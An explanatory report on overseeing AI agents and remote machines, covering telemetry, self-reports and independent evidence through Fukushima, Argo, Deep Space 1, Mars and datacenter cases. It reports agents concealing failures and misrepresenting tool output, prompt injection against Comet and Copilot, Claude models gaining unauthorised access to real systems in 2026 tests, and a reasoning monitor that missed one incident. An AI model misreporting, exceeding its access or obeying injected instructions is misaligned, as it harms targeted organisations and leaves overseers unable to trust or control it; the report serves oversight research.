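# Overseeing AI systems that act where human inspection is costly or dangerous

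## Where AI systems work out of sight, and what their overseers receive

Remote oversight of an AI system means judging what the system did without having been there. The system may be a robot in a reactor building, a vehicle on the seabed, a spacecraft, or a program doing office work in a datacenter. The overseer is the person or body that decides, from whatever information comes back, whether the system did its job and whether it did anything else. The operator owns or runs the site or the system, and the overseer checks the operator's claims. Papers on verification often call the overseer the "verifier" and the operator the "prover". One company may be both, as when a firm monitors its own software, or the two may be close to adversaries, as when an international inspector checks a government.

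An overseer who doubts a report can usually send someone to look. In some places, though, that is impossible, dangerous, or so expensive that it rarely happens.

### Four settings

Radiation is the obstacle to inspecting a damaged nuclear reactor. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down in 2011, but no one measured the radiation inside any of them until April 2026, China Daily (2026) reported. Workers threaded a thin fibre-optic scope with a small dosimeter through an old instrument pipe into the vessel of reactor 2. The dose rate there peaked at about 4.7 grays an hour, compared with about 4 millisieverts an hour on the floor where the crew worked, according to *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026) by TEPCO, the plant's owner. For gamma rays one gray is roughly one sievert, so the dose rate was more than a thousand times higher inside the vessel. A person there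 would receive 20 millisieverts in about 15 seconds. No worker at the plant received more than that in any month from December 2025 to February 2026, according to *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Machines go in instead, and in April 2026 IRID (2026), a Japanese research body for decommissioning, delivered a 22-metre, 4.6-ton robot arm that is to survey the containment around reactor 2 and attempt a trial retrieval of melted fuel.

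Divers cannot reach the deep sea because pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth. The ships and submersibles that can work there are expensive. *How little we've seen* (Bell, Johannes and colleagues, 2025) uses records of about 44,000 deep-sea dives to estimate that humans have seen less than 0.001% of the seafloor below 200 metres, an area about a tenth of the size of Belgium. Some 65% of the observations come from the waters of the United States, Japan or New Zealand (Mongabay, 2025). A regulator judging what a mining machine did to a stretch of seabed will often have no earlier images of it.

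In space, distance has the same effect and also delays communication. A radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, so a command and its answer take between six and 44. The same page gave 18 November 2026 as the date when the probe Voyager 1 would be a full light-day away, making the round trip two days. Because of the delay, drivers on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover live. They send a route in advance and learn later how the drive went. In December 2025, AI took over part of the drivers' work for the first time. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had chosen from orbital images and slope data. The engineers could test the plan on a virtual copy of the rover before they sent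 it, but they could not watch the drive as it happened.

Automated datacenters are safe to visit, but operators keep few people there because they need few and staff cost money. Industry representatives told the Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, that a typical site of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) may have around 50 full-time workers, half of them on contract (*Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024). Spread evenly over round-the-clock shifts for a week, that is about a dozen people at a time. At the large AI site in Abilene, Texas, the developer's agreement requires only 57 permanent jobs, though Quartz (2026) expected the actual number to be higher. The fully automated, or "lights-out", datacenter is still an aspiration, according to TechTarget's *The road to automation*. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta has begun testing robots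 that swap cables and restart servers, but they still need human supervision. One commercial site is already hard to enter. TechRadar's *China unveils world's first underwater data center* describes nearly 2,000 servers in sealed modules about 35 metres down, off Shanghai. For an outside overseer, who employs the staff matters more than how many there are, because the staff work for the operator and their accounts of the site also need checking.

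### Out of sight in an ordinary building

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, calling tools to search, edit files, run code, send messages and make payments. It may be as hard for its overseer to follow as a rover, even if it runs on a machine down the hall.

One reason is volume. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that customers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interfaces by October 2026, 40% more than three months before. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, so reading them all at an ordinary speed would take something like a hundred million people working without a break. The count covers every kind of use, not only agents, and no single overseer has to read all of it. But one person with one agent faces the same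 mismatch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve one step after another soon stop paying close attention.

An agent can also work across several systems at once, so that a small mistake in one spreads through the others, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. The records of what it did are scattered across those systems too. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that even a bank willing to pay would find the data divided among companies that do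 not share it. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, and no one caught it for two hours.

Software developers who supervise coding agents skim when they cannot read everything, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They use the agent's plan as a guide to what it did, and passing tests as a proxy for correct code. The study treats these habits as sensible adaptations, and developers with deadlines probably have few alternatives. But nothing visible changes when the habits stop being enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that outpace their overseers, and warns that the condition can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure slips through.

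The overseer of a reactor robot has too little evidence, while the overseer of a software agent has more than anyone can use, but in practice both rely on a few readings and a short account of what happened.

### Telemetry, self-report and independent evidence

Suppose an operator sends a robot to close a water valve in a contaminated room that nobody can enter. Some time later, information starts to arrive.

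Telemetry is the measurements that a distant machine or site sends automatically, such as the water pressure that a sensor on the pipe between the pump and the valve transmits every second. A rise in pressure could mean that the valve has closed or that debris has clogged the pipe further along, so the overseer has to work out what the number implies. The Fukushima reading also needed interpretation. TEPCO's dosimeter responds differently to different radioactive isotopes, so the same signal meant 4.7 grays an hour if the source was caesium-137 and 9.1 if it was cobalt-60. The company also inferred the depth of the probe from the length of cable its workers had fed in, without allowing for bends.

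The robot then sends the message "valve closed". This is a self-report, an account a system gives of its own actions, state or success. The robot may have strong evidence for it, perhaps from counting the turns of the handwheel and feeling it stop, but the overseer receives only the conclusion, and receives it from the system being overseen. Self-reports make up much of what overseers of software agents have to read. They include the closing summary, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought), and the plan that developers use as a guide to the work.

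Further down the pipe, in another room, a flow meter shows that the water has stopped. The robot cannot reach the meter or its cable, so it can change the reading only by changing the flow. The reading may therefore be independent evidence, meaning evidence whose content neither the system being overseen nor its operator can determine. The robot's lack of access meets only the first condition. If the operator bought the meter, calibrates it and owns the computer that stores its readings, an overseer who distrusts the operator has gained very little. This second condition matters to an outside inspector, though a company checking its own robot can ignore it.

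The same device can therefore be plain telemetry for one overseer and independent evidence for another, depending on who controls it and whom the overseer has reason to doubt. An independent reading can still be wrong. A flow meter can jam at zero, and a working one will also show zero if the pump has failed. The pressure sensor helps here because the pressure between the pump and the valve rose, and it would have fallen if the pump had stopped. Rising pressure and zero flow together mean that something is blocking the pipe, which neither reading could establish alone. The robot's message then explains what is blocking it.

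### How a report comes to be false

Any of these reports might be wrong, and the cause makes a difference to what the overseer should do about it.

Faults are the simplest cause. The pressure sensor sticks at an old value, or a cable corrodes. A second sensor of a different make is a good defence, since the two are unlikely to stick at the same time and in the same way.

A system can also make an honest error. The robot turns the handwheel until it stops, and its software infers that the valve has closed, but grit has jammed the thread and water is still getting through. All the robot's parts work, and it reports what its software inferred. Duplication helps much less here, because a second robot with the same software would stop at the same grit and send the same message. The overseer needs a source that does not assume a stopped handwheel means a closed valve, such as the flow meter.

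The third possibility is that someone, or the system itself, falsifies the report to deceive the overseer. Agreement among several reports is then weak evidence if a single party could have written them all. Unlike an accidental fault such as a corroded cable, a falsifier can also choose what to falsify based on what the overseer checks.

The operator has the most obvious motive to falsify reports. A contractor whose payment depends on a valve being closed has a reason to report that it is, and a government with a secret weapons programme has a much stronger reason to make its reactors look ordinary. An outside attacker may also interfere. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a web page with hidden instructions that directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker instruct the assistant, by email, to send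 out a user's sensitive files. The aim in both cases was theft, but an agent that follows instructions from a stranger's web page could presumably also be told what to report.

The remaining possible source of a misleading report is the AI itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools, gave reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. How often this happens is a separate issue, as is the more troubling problem of measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the sensors themselves show a good outcome that never occurred.

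With AI systems, the line between honest error and falsification is blurred. A language model may write "done" because its training rewarded reports of success, without any real intention to deceive, and the overseer can seldom tell the difference from the report. It may be more useful to ask where false reports occur. If they are as common in checked work as in unchecked work, they behave like honest errors, and ordinary spot checks will show roughly how many there are. If they are more common in unchecked work, the overseer needs the defences that work against a falsifier, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

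### The question, and the people who have worked on it longest

Engineers, auditors and arms controllers have all faced, in some form, the question of which combinations of evidence justify belief when nobody can go and look. The most developed answer comes from nuclear safeguards, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state formally declares what material and facilities it has and what it does with them, and the agency tests this declaration against evidence of its own.

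Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so between visits the agency relies on cameras, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and sensors whose data are cryptographically protected against alteration. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, counted more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities around the world. Suspicion falls on the state and its plant operators, because a reactor, unlike an AI agent, does not report on its own work.

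Some of the agency's sensors run unattended in areas where radiation keeps inspectors out. One such system measures the temperature and flow of the water in a research reactor's cooling circuit, and the agency can use these measurements to calculate how much power the reactor is producing. If the result is higher than the operator declared, an inspector can investigate, because the reactor may have been making plutonium.

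## What telemetry shows and what it leaves out

An inspector can get the wrong power figure from the sensors on a research reactor's cooling circuit, even though sensors can't deceive on purpose, because there are many steps between the water in the pipe and the number on the screen.

The chain starts with a physical state, here the heat going into the water. A sensor turns part of that state into a signal. A thermometer, for example, measures the temperature at one spot in one pipe and misses a second pipe. Onboard processing then converts the signal into degrees and may average it over ten minutes, which nearly hides a one-minute surge. A program selects the readings to store or send, often by a rule that someone wrote years earlier. Transmission may lose some readings or deliver them late. Finally, a person or another program interprets the readings that arrive by calculating the power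 and deciding whether any difference from the declared power matters. A mistake at any step carries through to the final number, and no one can tell from that number where the mistake occurred.

### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to let pressure out of the cooling system, then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Water escaped through it for more than two hours before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

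The President's Commission on the accident found that the relief valve's indicator light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, so it was supposed to remedy this same failure. Whenever the valve worked, the light matched its position, which may be why the difference between the command and the position did not seem urgent.

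The operators had other evidence. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, as it would be with reactor water running through it, but the valve had been leaking for some time and the crew had got used to high readings there. Another gauge showed plenty of water in the pressurizer, the tank that the valve was attached to, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. But steam elsewhere in the system was pushing that level up while the core ran short of water. Most of the instruments were working, but none measured the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from quantities that normally changed with it.

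Logs from software agents often have the same limitation. An entry recording a command to delete a file is good evidence that the agent sent the command, but the file may still be there.

### Cameras in a reactor

Radiation wears out electronics, so engineers measure a camera's life by the total dose it can withstand. The camera on a robot that entered reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in 2015 could withstand about 1,000 sieverts. Dose rates there were below 10 sieverts an hour, so it could last around four days, according to IRID's *Survey Device (Shape-changing Robot) Deployed to Inspect Interior of Primary Containment Vessel* (2015). At 80 sieverts an hour, a rate TEPCO has estimated for part of reactor 2's containment, the same camera would last half a day. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, wants cameras for the debris work to survive at least 100,000 grays, or about seven weeks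 at that rate.

In September 2024 TEPCO was about to pick up its first fragment of melted fuel with a telescopic arm when two of the arm's four cameras stopped sending images. Those two were at the tip and showed the gripper and its surroundings. ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reported that the operators could not take the sample without them. Engineers switched the cameras off and on in an area with less radiation and later tried a higher voltage, but neither worked, according to TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024). The company thought radiation was a probable cause. It had to fit new cameras and resumed work in late October, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). By October 2026, when another arm with several cameras went in, TEPCO had removed about 0.9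 grams of debris in total, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

A dead camera delays work, but the blank screen makes the failure obvious. An error from 2017 was much harder to notice. TEPCO had been estimating the dose rate by counting the bright specks that radiation makes in a camera's image. In January, images from a camera that workers had inserted through a guide pipe gave an estimate of 530 sieverts an hour at one spot in reactor 2's containment, and in February, images from a robot's camera gave 650 at another. Some news reports mistook the first figure for the radiation level around the power station, and TEPCO's *Investigation inside the pedestal for Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel* (2017) corrected them.

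The radiation estimates of 530 and 650 were about eight times too high. TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (July 2017) traces the error to two causes. First, the software counted a pixel as a speck if it was brighter than a set threshold. That threshold was 70 during calibration, but staff had lowered it to 50 to test the equipment where there was little radiation, and nobody changed it back. Restoring it lowered the estimate of 530 to 170. Second, TEPCO had calibrated the method with cobalt-60, whereas most of the radiation in the reactor comes from caesium-137, which makes more specks for the same dose. Allowing for that lowered the estimate to 70. The same two corrections lowered the estimate of 650 to 80.

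TEPCO's original margin of error for the first figure ran from 370 to 690, so the corrected value fell far outside it. The margin was based on the scatter in the calibration tests, so it did not account for a wrong setting. Other evidence had seemed to support the high figures. The robot that measured 650 was rated to tolerate 1,000 sieverts and developed problems after about two hours, roughly as expected at that dose rate. At the corrected rate it would have received only about 160, so either its tolerance was lower than advertised or something else went wrong. TEPCO rechecked its method because the high figures were so far from those of a 2013 survey, which had found 20 to 40 grays an hour. The earlier team had calibrated its camera with video from inside the containment and readings from an ionisation chamber, a different type of instrument.

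### Ocean floats that nobody collects

The Argo programme has thousands of robotic floats drifting in the world's oceans. A float sinks, measures temperature and salinity on its way back up, and transmits the readings by satellite. Crews rarely retrieve one, so a salinity sensor that has developed a small error can keep producing plausible numbers for years.

*Argo salinity* (Wong, Gilson and Cabanes, 2023) describes how the programme's analysts on shore detect the drift. They concentrate on deep water, where the salinity at a given temperature changes very little. They use measurements from ships, and from other floats that have already passed their checks, to estimate the salinity a float should have recorded along its route. They then calculate a correction by fitting the float's record to this estimate over many profiles, so that they don't mistake a passing eddy for a fault. An experienced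 person still has to decide whether the difference comes from the sensor or from a real change in the ocean. Corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement.

When Wong and colleagues did their analysis, about 54% of all profiles were good as transmitted. Sensor drift had made about 10% read too salty and about 4% too fresh, by amounts the analysts could correct. Another 12% were unusable, and 20% had not yet been evaluated. Most of the corrections were smaller than 0.03 on a scale where ordinary seawater is about 35, but the changes climate researchers look for are also tiny. Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products* summarises work by Liu and colleagues (2024), who found an unrealistic rise in average salinity in most of the ocean datasets they examined. The rise was equivalent to a fall in sea level of about a millimetre a year.

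It is hard to say how well the corrections work everywhere. On average, the corrected profiles agree with ship measurements almost exactly, and 64% of the differences are within 0.01. But only about 20% of the profiles could be compared with a ship measurement, even though the analysis accepted measurements taken up to three degrees away and 15 years apart from the profile. The analysts had also used the same ship data to make the corrections, so the comparison is not a fully independent test, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

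The early floats sent their data over a satellite link so slow that they spent between six and 18 hours at the surface after each profile. The water there contaminated the sensors, which contributed to errors in the data. In 2001–2002, salinity readings had drifted too low in about 28% of profiles. A faster link later cut the time at the surface to around half an hour, and the problem declined.

### When the link is too narrow

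Slow links are normal for machines in remote places. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. Signals from Mars take longer to arrive, and a rover's direct link to Earth does not necessarily carry data any faster. The table shows how long a one-megabyte photograph would take to send, excluding the delay. The rates are typical, and some underwater links are several times faster.

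| Link | One-way delay | Data rate | Time to send the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, from a vehicle 4 km below a ship | Just under 3 seconds | About 5,000 bits a second | 27 minutes |
| Radio, from a Mars rover direct to Earth | 3 to 22 minutes | 500 to 32,000 bits a second | 4 minutes to 4.4 hours |
| Radio, from a Mars rover to an orbiter | 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, plus any wait for the orbiter | Up to 2 million bits a second | 4 seconds |

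Sending data to the orbiter is much faster, but the orbiter is in a good position for only about eight minutes at a time. In that time the rover can send roughly 100 to 250 million bits, or between 12 and 30 such photographs. A machine that collects more than its link can carry has to leave something out. The overseer cannot choose what to omit without having seen it, so the machine has to select what to send, following whatever rules its designers gave it.

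### Four tones from Deep Space 1

NASA took this a long way on Deep Space 1, a probe it launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, describes a system in which the spacecraft assessed its own health and sent one of four radio tones, which amounts to two bits of information. The first tone meant that all was well, the second that something interesting but not urgent had happened, the third that the ground should make contact within a certain time, and the fourth that there was an emergency. If the tone called for contact, the spacecraft would follow it with a summary of the important data since the last contact.

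The tone was a self-report, although it came from a machine with no motive to deceive. Small antennas could pick it up, and DeCoste and colleagues calculated that tones could replace enough ordinary contacts to save 30 hours of antenna time, or $18,248, every four weeks. Tones could also make the mission safer. Deep Space 1's ion engine needed to run for weeks at a time, and with one full contact a week, it might be off for days before anyone knew. A short tone between contacts would reveal the problem sooner. The onboard software also checked its sensors every second, much more often than the ground received readings, so it caught brief events that engineers would normally have missed.

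In exchange, the ground team had to trust the limits the software used to define normal readings, and in February 1999 some of those limits were wrong. Soon after engineers turned the summaries on, several channels raised alarms because the team had set many of the limits in physical units while the spacecraft stored much of the data as raw numbers. The team fixed this and tried again in March. This time, some sensors that could only read from 0 to 255 showed negative values because the flight software misread everything above 127. A reading of 200, for example, became −56. Until the team rewrote the software, they could not set working limits for any sensor whose normal range included both 127 and 128.

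The team noticed both mistakes because they produced alarms. Limits so wide that nothing ever crossed them would have produced a reassuring tone instead. DeCoste and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. They wanted separate limits for activities such as cruising and manoeuvring, but the spacecraft's engineers generally gave them one set for everything. Limits wide enough for the worst case can hide a problem during a quiet period.

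The experiment succeeded as a test of communications. In three trials in April 1999, the software chose the tone, and ground staff identified it without knowing in advance which tone to expect. There is much less evidence on whether the spacecraft would have chosen correctly in an emergency. The spacecraft carried software to send the urgent tone when it entered standby, its protective mode for faults it could not fix, but the team never enabled that software.

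The absence of a tone from Deep Space 1 was also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the beacon was off, the antenna was pointing the wrong way, or the spacecraft was in trouble. Engineers proposed that a space telescope then being planned should send a single tone only if something went wrong. DeCoste and colleagues point out that operators could not then tell a healthy telescope from one too badly damaged to transmit. A regular "all is well" tone avoids this problem because operators can treat its absence as a warning.

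The method is still in use on New Horizons, which is now far beyond Pluto. The spacecraft woke in June 2026 after 321 days of hibernation, during which its computer monitored its condition and sent a status tone every week. NASA (2026) reported that every tone was "green". Confirmation that the spacecraft had woken took 8 hours and 52 minutes to reach Earth. It was in good health, so in this case the tones were accurate.

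### When an AI does the choosing

Deep Space 1 mostly used fixed limits. If the software was correct, a week without alarms meant that every monitored reading had stayed within its range, and anyone with the list of limits could look up those ranges. The probe also carried an early example of a less transparent method, a statistical network that had learned from past data what each of ten temperature sensors should read. The network raised three alarms during the main mission. Two were harmless side effects of the spacecraft turning to take navigation pictures, and DeCoste and colleagues had not explained the third when they wrote their report.

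A modern AI model could summarize telemetry far better than a table of limits can, because it could describe a fault that nobody had anticipated. But an overseer cannot tell why the summary leaves something out. If it does not mention the left wheel, the wheel may have been fine, or the model may never have checked it or may have judged the noise unimportant.

A further problem arises when the AI that selects the evidence is also doing the work. If the robot that mistook a jammed handwheel for a closed valve is asked for its most informative picture, it will probably send one of the handwheel, since it has no reason to think the pipe is interesting. The misunderstanding that caused the error also determines which evidence the overseer gets. This can happen without deception, and an AI that wanted to hide something could mislead the overseer even more easily. Japan's government and TEPCO plan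 to use AI-controlled robots to help retrieve Fukushima's melted fuel, according to a Korean news report, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), so they may soon face this problem.

One partial remedy is to keep part of the link outside the AI's control. Deep Space 1 recorded a snapshot of every channel about every 15 minutes, whether or not the software had detected an event. The snapshots were too sparse to explain a fault, but an overseer could compare them with the summaries. When DeCoste and colleagues were writing, planned missions to Europa and Pluto were expected to send back only about 5% of their engineering data. Even a small part of that, sent on a schedule the AI could not alter, would give the overseer some data the AI had not chosen.

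### Do more sensors make telemetry trustworthy?

Installing several sensors sometimes compensates for an unreliable one. In 2017, one of TEPCO's robots carried four dosimeters. To save time, the team calculated a dose rate from only two of them and got 210 grays an hour. It later compared all four and found that one consistently read much higher than the others. The team then recalculated using all four, allowing for their differences, and got 70 grays an hour.

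The comparison worked because only one sensor was bad. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being badly wrong when the overseer needs it. If three sensors fail independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors together, such as a manufacturing defect. The chance that all three fail from a shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Independent failures add less than one in a million to this, so the chance that all three are wrong is about a thousand times higher than if every failure were independent.

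Engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps, since even with ten the chance that all are wrong would be about one in a thousand. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but even if only one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, the chance would be one in ten thousand, still a hundred times higher than with independent sensors. Meanwhile, the overseer sees matching readings and has good reason to trust them.

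Argo's salinity errors had a shared cause of this sort. From 2015, one manufacturer, Sea-Bird Scientific, produced salinity sensors with a protective material that deteriorated early. Argo's *Salinity errors Sept 2018* (2020) shows that the bias became clearly more common after serial number 6000. In 2017–2018, sensor drift made about 17% of the year's profiles too salty. The manufacturer changed its process in 2018 and recalled a later batch in 2021, but many affected sensors were still at sea after the recall, according to Argo (2021). Averaging over more floats does not remove such a bias. If 17 sensors in every 100 read 0.02 too high, the average will be 0.0034 too high however many floats there are.

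Measurements can share a source of error outside the hardware. TEPCO's two high estimates came from different cameras on different days, but both were wrong by nearly the same factor because they used the same threshold and calibration curve. At Three Mile Island, three more lights wired to the same closing signal would have gone out together. Two copies of one AI model reading the same data are likely to overlook many of the same things.

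A sensor that works on a different principle is a more useful check than another copy of the same sensor, provided that the two do not share a power supply, software or calibration. An ionisation chamber provided this kind of check on the cameras at Fukushima, and measurements from ships provide it for the Argo floats. But such checks are the hardest to arrange in remote places, and most Argo profiles still have no ship measurement nearby.

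## Limits set before the machine is out of reach

When independent checks are hard to arrange, an overseer can decide beforehand what the machine may do and what it must do if it loses contact. Engineers set such limits in three main ways.

Before a robot enters a contaminated room to close a valve, its team can test its route and every arm movement in a computer model of the building. Testing a particular plan before the machine carries it out is called plan validation. It depends on the model being accurate, so it will miss a pallet left in the corridor since the model was last updated.

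The team can also set an operating envelope, the range of actions and conditions that the machine must stay within whatever it plans to do. For instance, the robot may turn the handwheel with no more than a certain force and may not enter the pump room. An envelope suits a machine that makes its own plans, because nobody has to see a plan for the limits to work. But if the same software chooses the actions and enforces the limits, one mistake in it can both cause a dangerous action and keep the limits from stopping it.

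Safe mode is a simple state that a machine enters automatically when it detects a serious fault or loses contact. A robot might stop its motors and wait for a signal. A spacecraft typically turns its solar panels to the Sun, switches off nonessential equipment and listens for a signal from Earth. The machine gets no work done in safe mode. Safe mode also relies on waiting being safe, which it may not be if a robot stops with a valve half closed and water still running.

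### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA handed much of the control of Deep Space 1, the probe that had tested the beacon tones, to an AI program called Remote Agent. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as an hour of navigation work a day, and it worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive broke the tasks into commands, and a diagnosis program inferred from sensor readings which component had failed and suggested a repair. Together they controlled the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the probe's orientation and some power switches.

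*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) points out that nobody on the ground could intervene between Remote Agent making a plan and executing it. The team therefore relied on other limits. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that a single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable the whole experiment. If a fault ruined a plan, Remote Agent would keep the probe idle in a safe configuration while making another. Late in the project, when fixing a bug would have meant repeating too many tests, the team often left the bug in and restricted the scenario to avoid it.

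The team could test only a sample of what might happen. The planner might have to restart at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day scenario. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests exposed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or about 14 minutes in total. The team wrote contingency procedures for such failures.

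On 6 May an anomaly put the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. To save time, the team skipped a 12-hour trial run meant to build confidence and went straight to the two-day scenario.

Remote Agent took over the probe on 17 May, and its planner was soon searching through far more options than it had in the final rehearsal the day before. The file of target asteroids on the probe differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness, which seems fair, but the mismatch also means that the rehearsal had tested the wrong problem.

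The next morning the engine failed to stop on schedule. The executive ran several strands of code at once, and two of them were stuck, each waiting for a signal from the other. The underlying mistake is common. A strand checks whether anything has changed, finds nothing, and sleeps until a signal wakes it. If the change happens after the check but before the strand is asleep, the signal has no effect, and the strand keeps waiting for an event that has already happened. The fix is to prevent any interruption between the check and the sleep.

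This failure had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground, including more than 300 hours of system tests. But if such failures occur at random at a constant rate, 300 hours without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one failure per 100 hours. At that rate, 38% of two-day flights would fail.

In 1997 Havelund and colleagues examined another part of the executive with a model checker, a program that works through every order in which the strands could run. It found five errors, one with the same pattern as the fault that later occurred in flight. The searches took seconds, but preparing a simplified version of the code by hand had taken about 12 person-weeks.

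The engineers used simple commands to collect information from the stuck program, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met. They found the cause by late afternoon and soon wrote a correction. The mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough and they thought the fault was very unlikely to recur in a short run. So the team prepared a six-hour scenario overnight, with a fallback procedure, and flew it on 21 May with the fault still in the code. During this run a message about the engine was lost, and Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real one. This did no harm, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. The engineers had been able to stop the first run without anyone having foreseen the deadlock, which testing had missed.

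### Checking a plan before it goes to Mars

Claude ran on Earth when it planned the Perseverance rover's drives of 210 and 246 metres in December 2025, so engineers could examine its work before the rover acted on it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude wrote the commands for a path of roughly 400 metres. According to JPL, human planners usually put waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to keep the rover away from hazards.

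Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through JPL's virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The stated purpose was to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Passing this check did not guarantee a safe drive, because the simulation could not reveal a collision with a rock missing from its map. The real rover had some protection against unmapped rocks because it compared possible paths with its own view of the ground as it drove. Two successful drives are too few to show much about how often such plans would fail, but a bad plan would have had to get past both the engineers' checks and the rover's navigation.

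### Cooling a datacenter every five minutes

A rover can wait while people check its plan, but a datacenter's cooling system needs frequent adjustment. Google's 2016 AI for cooling only recommended adjustments, and the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. In 2018, Google let a later version make the adjustments directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI that controlled datacenter cooling. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. It then sent the chosen instructions to the datacenter, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before acting. A fault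 in the AI could therefore produce a bad instruction without disabling the second check.

If the AI broke a limit, the system would switch automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls would then run the cooling. This fallback is more useful than a spacecraft's safe mode because the datacenter keeps working.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to around 30%, compared with performance before AI control. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. Little public information is available about what has replaced the 2018 design. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described Google's machine-learning cooling in the present tense, so some version of it is probably still running.

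### When the surroundings are not what the overseer thinks

Anyone who sets limits in advance must make assumptions about where the machine will work. Remote Agent's planner ran into a harmless exception when its asteroid file differed from what was expected. In several 2026 incidents, the mistaken assumption was much more serious.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Because these were tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not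 identify it until August.

The isolation was supposed to make it safe to let a model attack whatever it could find. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise, so with the isolation gone, almost nothing marked its limits. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target, partly because the model could reach it.

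Anthropic's view of the models' part in the incidents changed. When it published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. Researchers reran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

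Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' written reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was involved. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

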